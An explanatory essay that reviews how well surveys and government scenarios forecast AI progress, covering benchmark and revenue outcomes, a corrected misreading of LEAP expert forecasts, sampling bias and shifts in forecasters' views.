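A 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, included both kinds of question. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half predicted that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

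| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
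| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents predicted AI capabilities fairly well but social and economic outcomes badly. AI companies earned nearly twice as much as the respondents predicted, while public concern rose much less than they expected. Some had thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a leading public issue within the year.

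Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the higher figure, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, gives only $19.2 billion. LEAP's forecast of AI-assisted work hours also started from a figure that turned out to be too low, though use is so far roughly on course to reach the 18% of work hours that experts expect in 2030.

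Forecasters seem to have underestimated government action. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance of a restricted release by 2028. The US began to intervene within weeks, though its first steps may not meet the question's terms.

These results don't support applying one correction to every forecast, such as moving all the dates earlier. Revenue can grow quickly because a company can sell a new model to millions of people at once. Carbon-capture plants take years to build, and forecasters expected too much of them. Forecasts of robots or power stations in 2030 could therefore be too optimistic even if forecasts of software are too cautious. Public opinion and regulation depend heavily on events.

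### The UK's 2023 scenarios in hindsight

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, published in January 2024, was the UK government's first set of AI scenarios for 2030. It describes five futures that officials and experts developed quickly for an international safety summit in November 2023.

| Scenario | Main features in 2030 | How late 2026 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Capable but unreliable open models cause serious harm | Capable open models exist, but closed models caused some of the best-known incidents |
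| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs with specialised AI, and the public objects strongly | The public is worried, but job losses are small and the leading systems are general |
| AI "Wild West" | Many owners run moderately capable systems, and criminal tools multiply | Criminal use is rising, but the best systems are much more capable |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Highly general AI spreads quickly, and evaluators may be unable to test one system fully | Capability and testing problems fit well, but few firms give AI much autonomy |
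| AI Disappoints | AI improves more slowly than many expected | AI has improved much faster |

The office also predicted that a few large technology companies would dominate frontier AI over the next few years, and that more general systems would be harder to evaluate. Both predictions have been largely accurate. Its scenarios placed less emphasis on the possibility that highly capable AI would cause few job losses, which is what has happened.

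A close match among the five scenarios is weak evidence of the writers' foresight, because they deliberately covered a wide range, from slow to very rapid progress. The failure of AI Disappoints is more informative, because by 2026 AI had already advanced beyond what that scenario described for 2030.

The writers also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, so a reader who took the five scenarios as a sample of likely futures would have been too pessimistic.

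### What did "a 23% chance of rapid progress" mean?

When the institute launched LEAP in November 2025, it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match in December 2030.

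The two can be very different. A politician whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. In the LEAP question, the expected share depends on how the panel would vote in each possible future:

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened and *b* is the share who would choose it if it didn't. Three invented panellists could all answer 23% with very different beliefs about *p*:

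| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

The third panellist might expect software to advance quickly and robots slowly, so that half the panel would choose "moderate" even in a future she considers rapid.

Critics also objected that panellists could not choose an option slower than the slow scenario, which already includes robots that load dishwashers. One of the researchers replied that the wording "best matching" covers progress slower or faster than the descriptions. The researcher also defended asking people to predict the panel's later judgement, saying it gives organisers an answer they can score.

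The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the main criticism and corrected its paper and launch announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the change and credit the blogger titotal with a full explanation of the error.

The mistake affects any overall forecast that combines forecasts for rapid and slower progress. It does not affect forecasts that assume rapid progress, such as the experts' 1% chance of a global catastrophe by 2030. If rapid progress has a 4% chance, and the experts' forecast for slow progress applies in all other cases, the overall risk of catastrophe is about 0.12%. If rapid progress has a 46% chance, the overall risk is about 0.5%.

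In spring 2026, the institute reported that LEAP experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. That date assumes that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, which the experts considered 80% likely. Their answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% several years later.

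Definitions can matter even more. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The second milestone also requires society to put the machines to work, but 69 years is a surprisingly long time for that. Rewording the same milestone can shift researchers' answers by 10 to 15 years.

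### Who answers, and who gains?

A survey's majority view can depend on who responds. CFR's narrow majority for dispersion depended on its many older respondents. If people aged 65 and over had made up 20% of the sample instead of 41%, about 51% of respondents would have expected concentration.

Reweighting by age is possible because older people answered in large numbers, but it cannot correct for a sample in which 84% of members are in North America and hardly any are in Africa or Latin America. CFR's results are better evidence of what American foreign-policy specialists expect than of what experts worldwide expect.

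Commercial interests may bias developers' forecasts. Predicting powerful AI can help a company attract investors and staff, while admitting to dangerous abilities may invite regulation. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, far sooner than most of LEAP's experts do. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting organisations be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. However, they used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of their own review, under human direction.

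Ignoring developers would have been a mistake in some recent cases. Google DeepMind's prediction about Navier–Stokes was better than the panel's. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid reporting strong hacking abilities. Insiders also don't always exaggerate. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any" of the six unsolved Millennium problems when the company set its model to work on them, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

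Developers know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, so their short-term forecasts of capability deserve attention. They have no such advantage in predicting what hospitals will buy or legislators will ban.

### How forecasters changed their minds

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040. On their ten-level scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

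| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Among participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The small rise in the average therefore combines larger changes in both directions.

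Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did. In the 2022 tournament, they were much more doubtful about AI progress than experts, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. The 2022 and 2026 groups of superforecasters were not identical, so this does not prove that the same people learned from their mistakes.

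Researchers' forecast dates have moved further. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier.

A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now, so her future revisions should be about as likely to go down as up. If a panel keeps revising its forecasts towards faster progress, it is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. One revision is not enough to establish this about LEAP. But its panellists last rated AI's impact before AI solved a Millennium problem and before the US suspended access to a leading model, so their next answers should show whether they are reacting too slowly.
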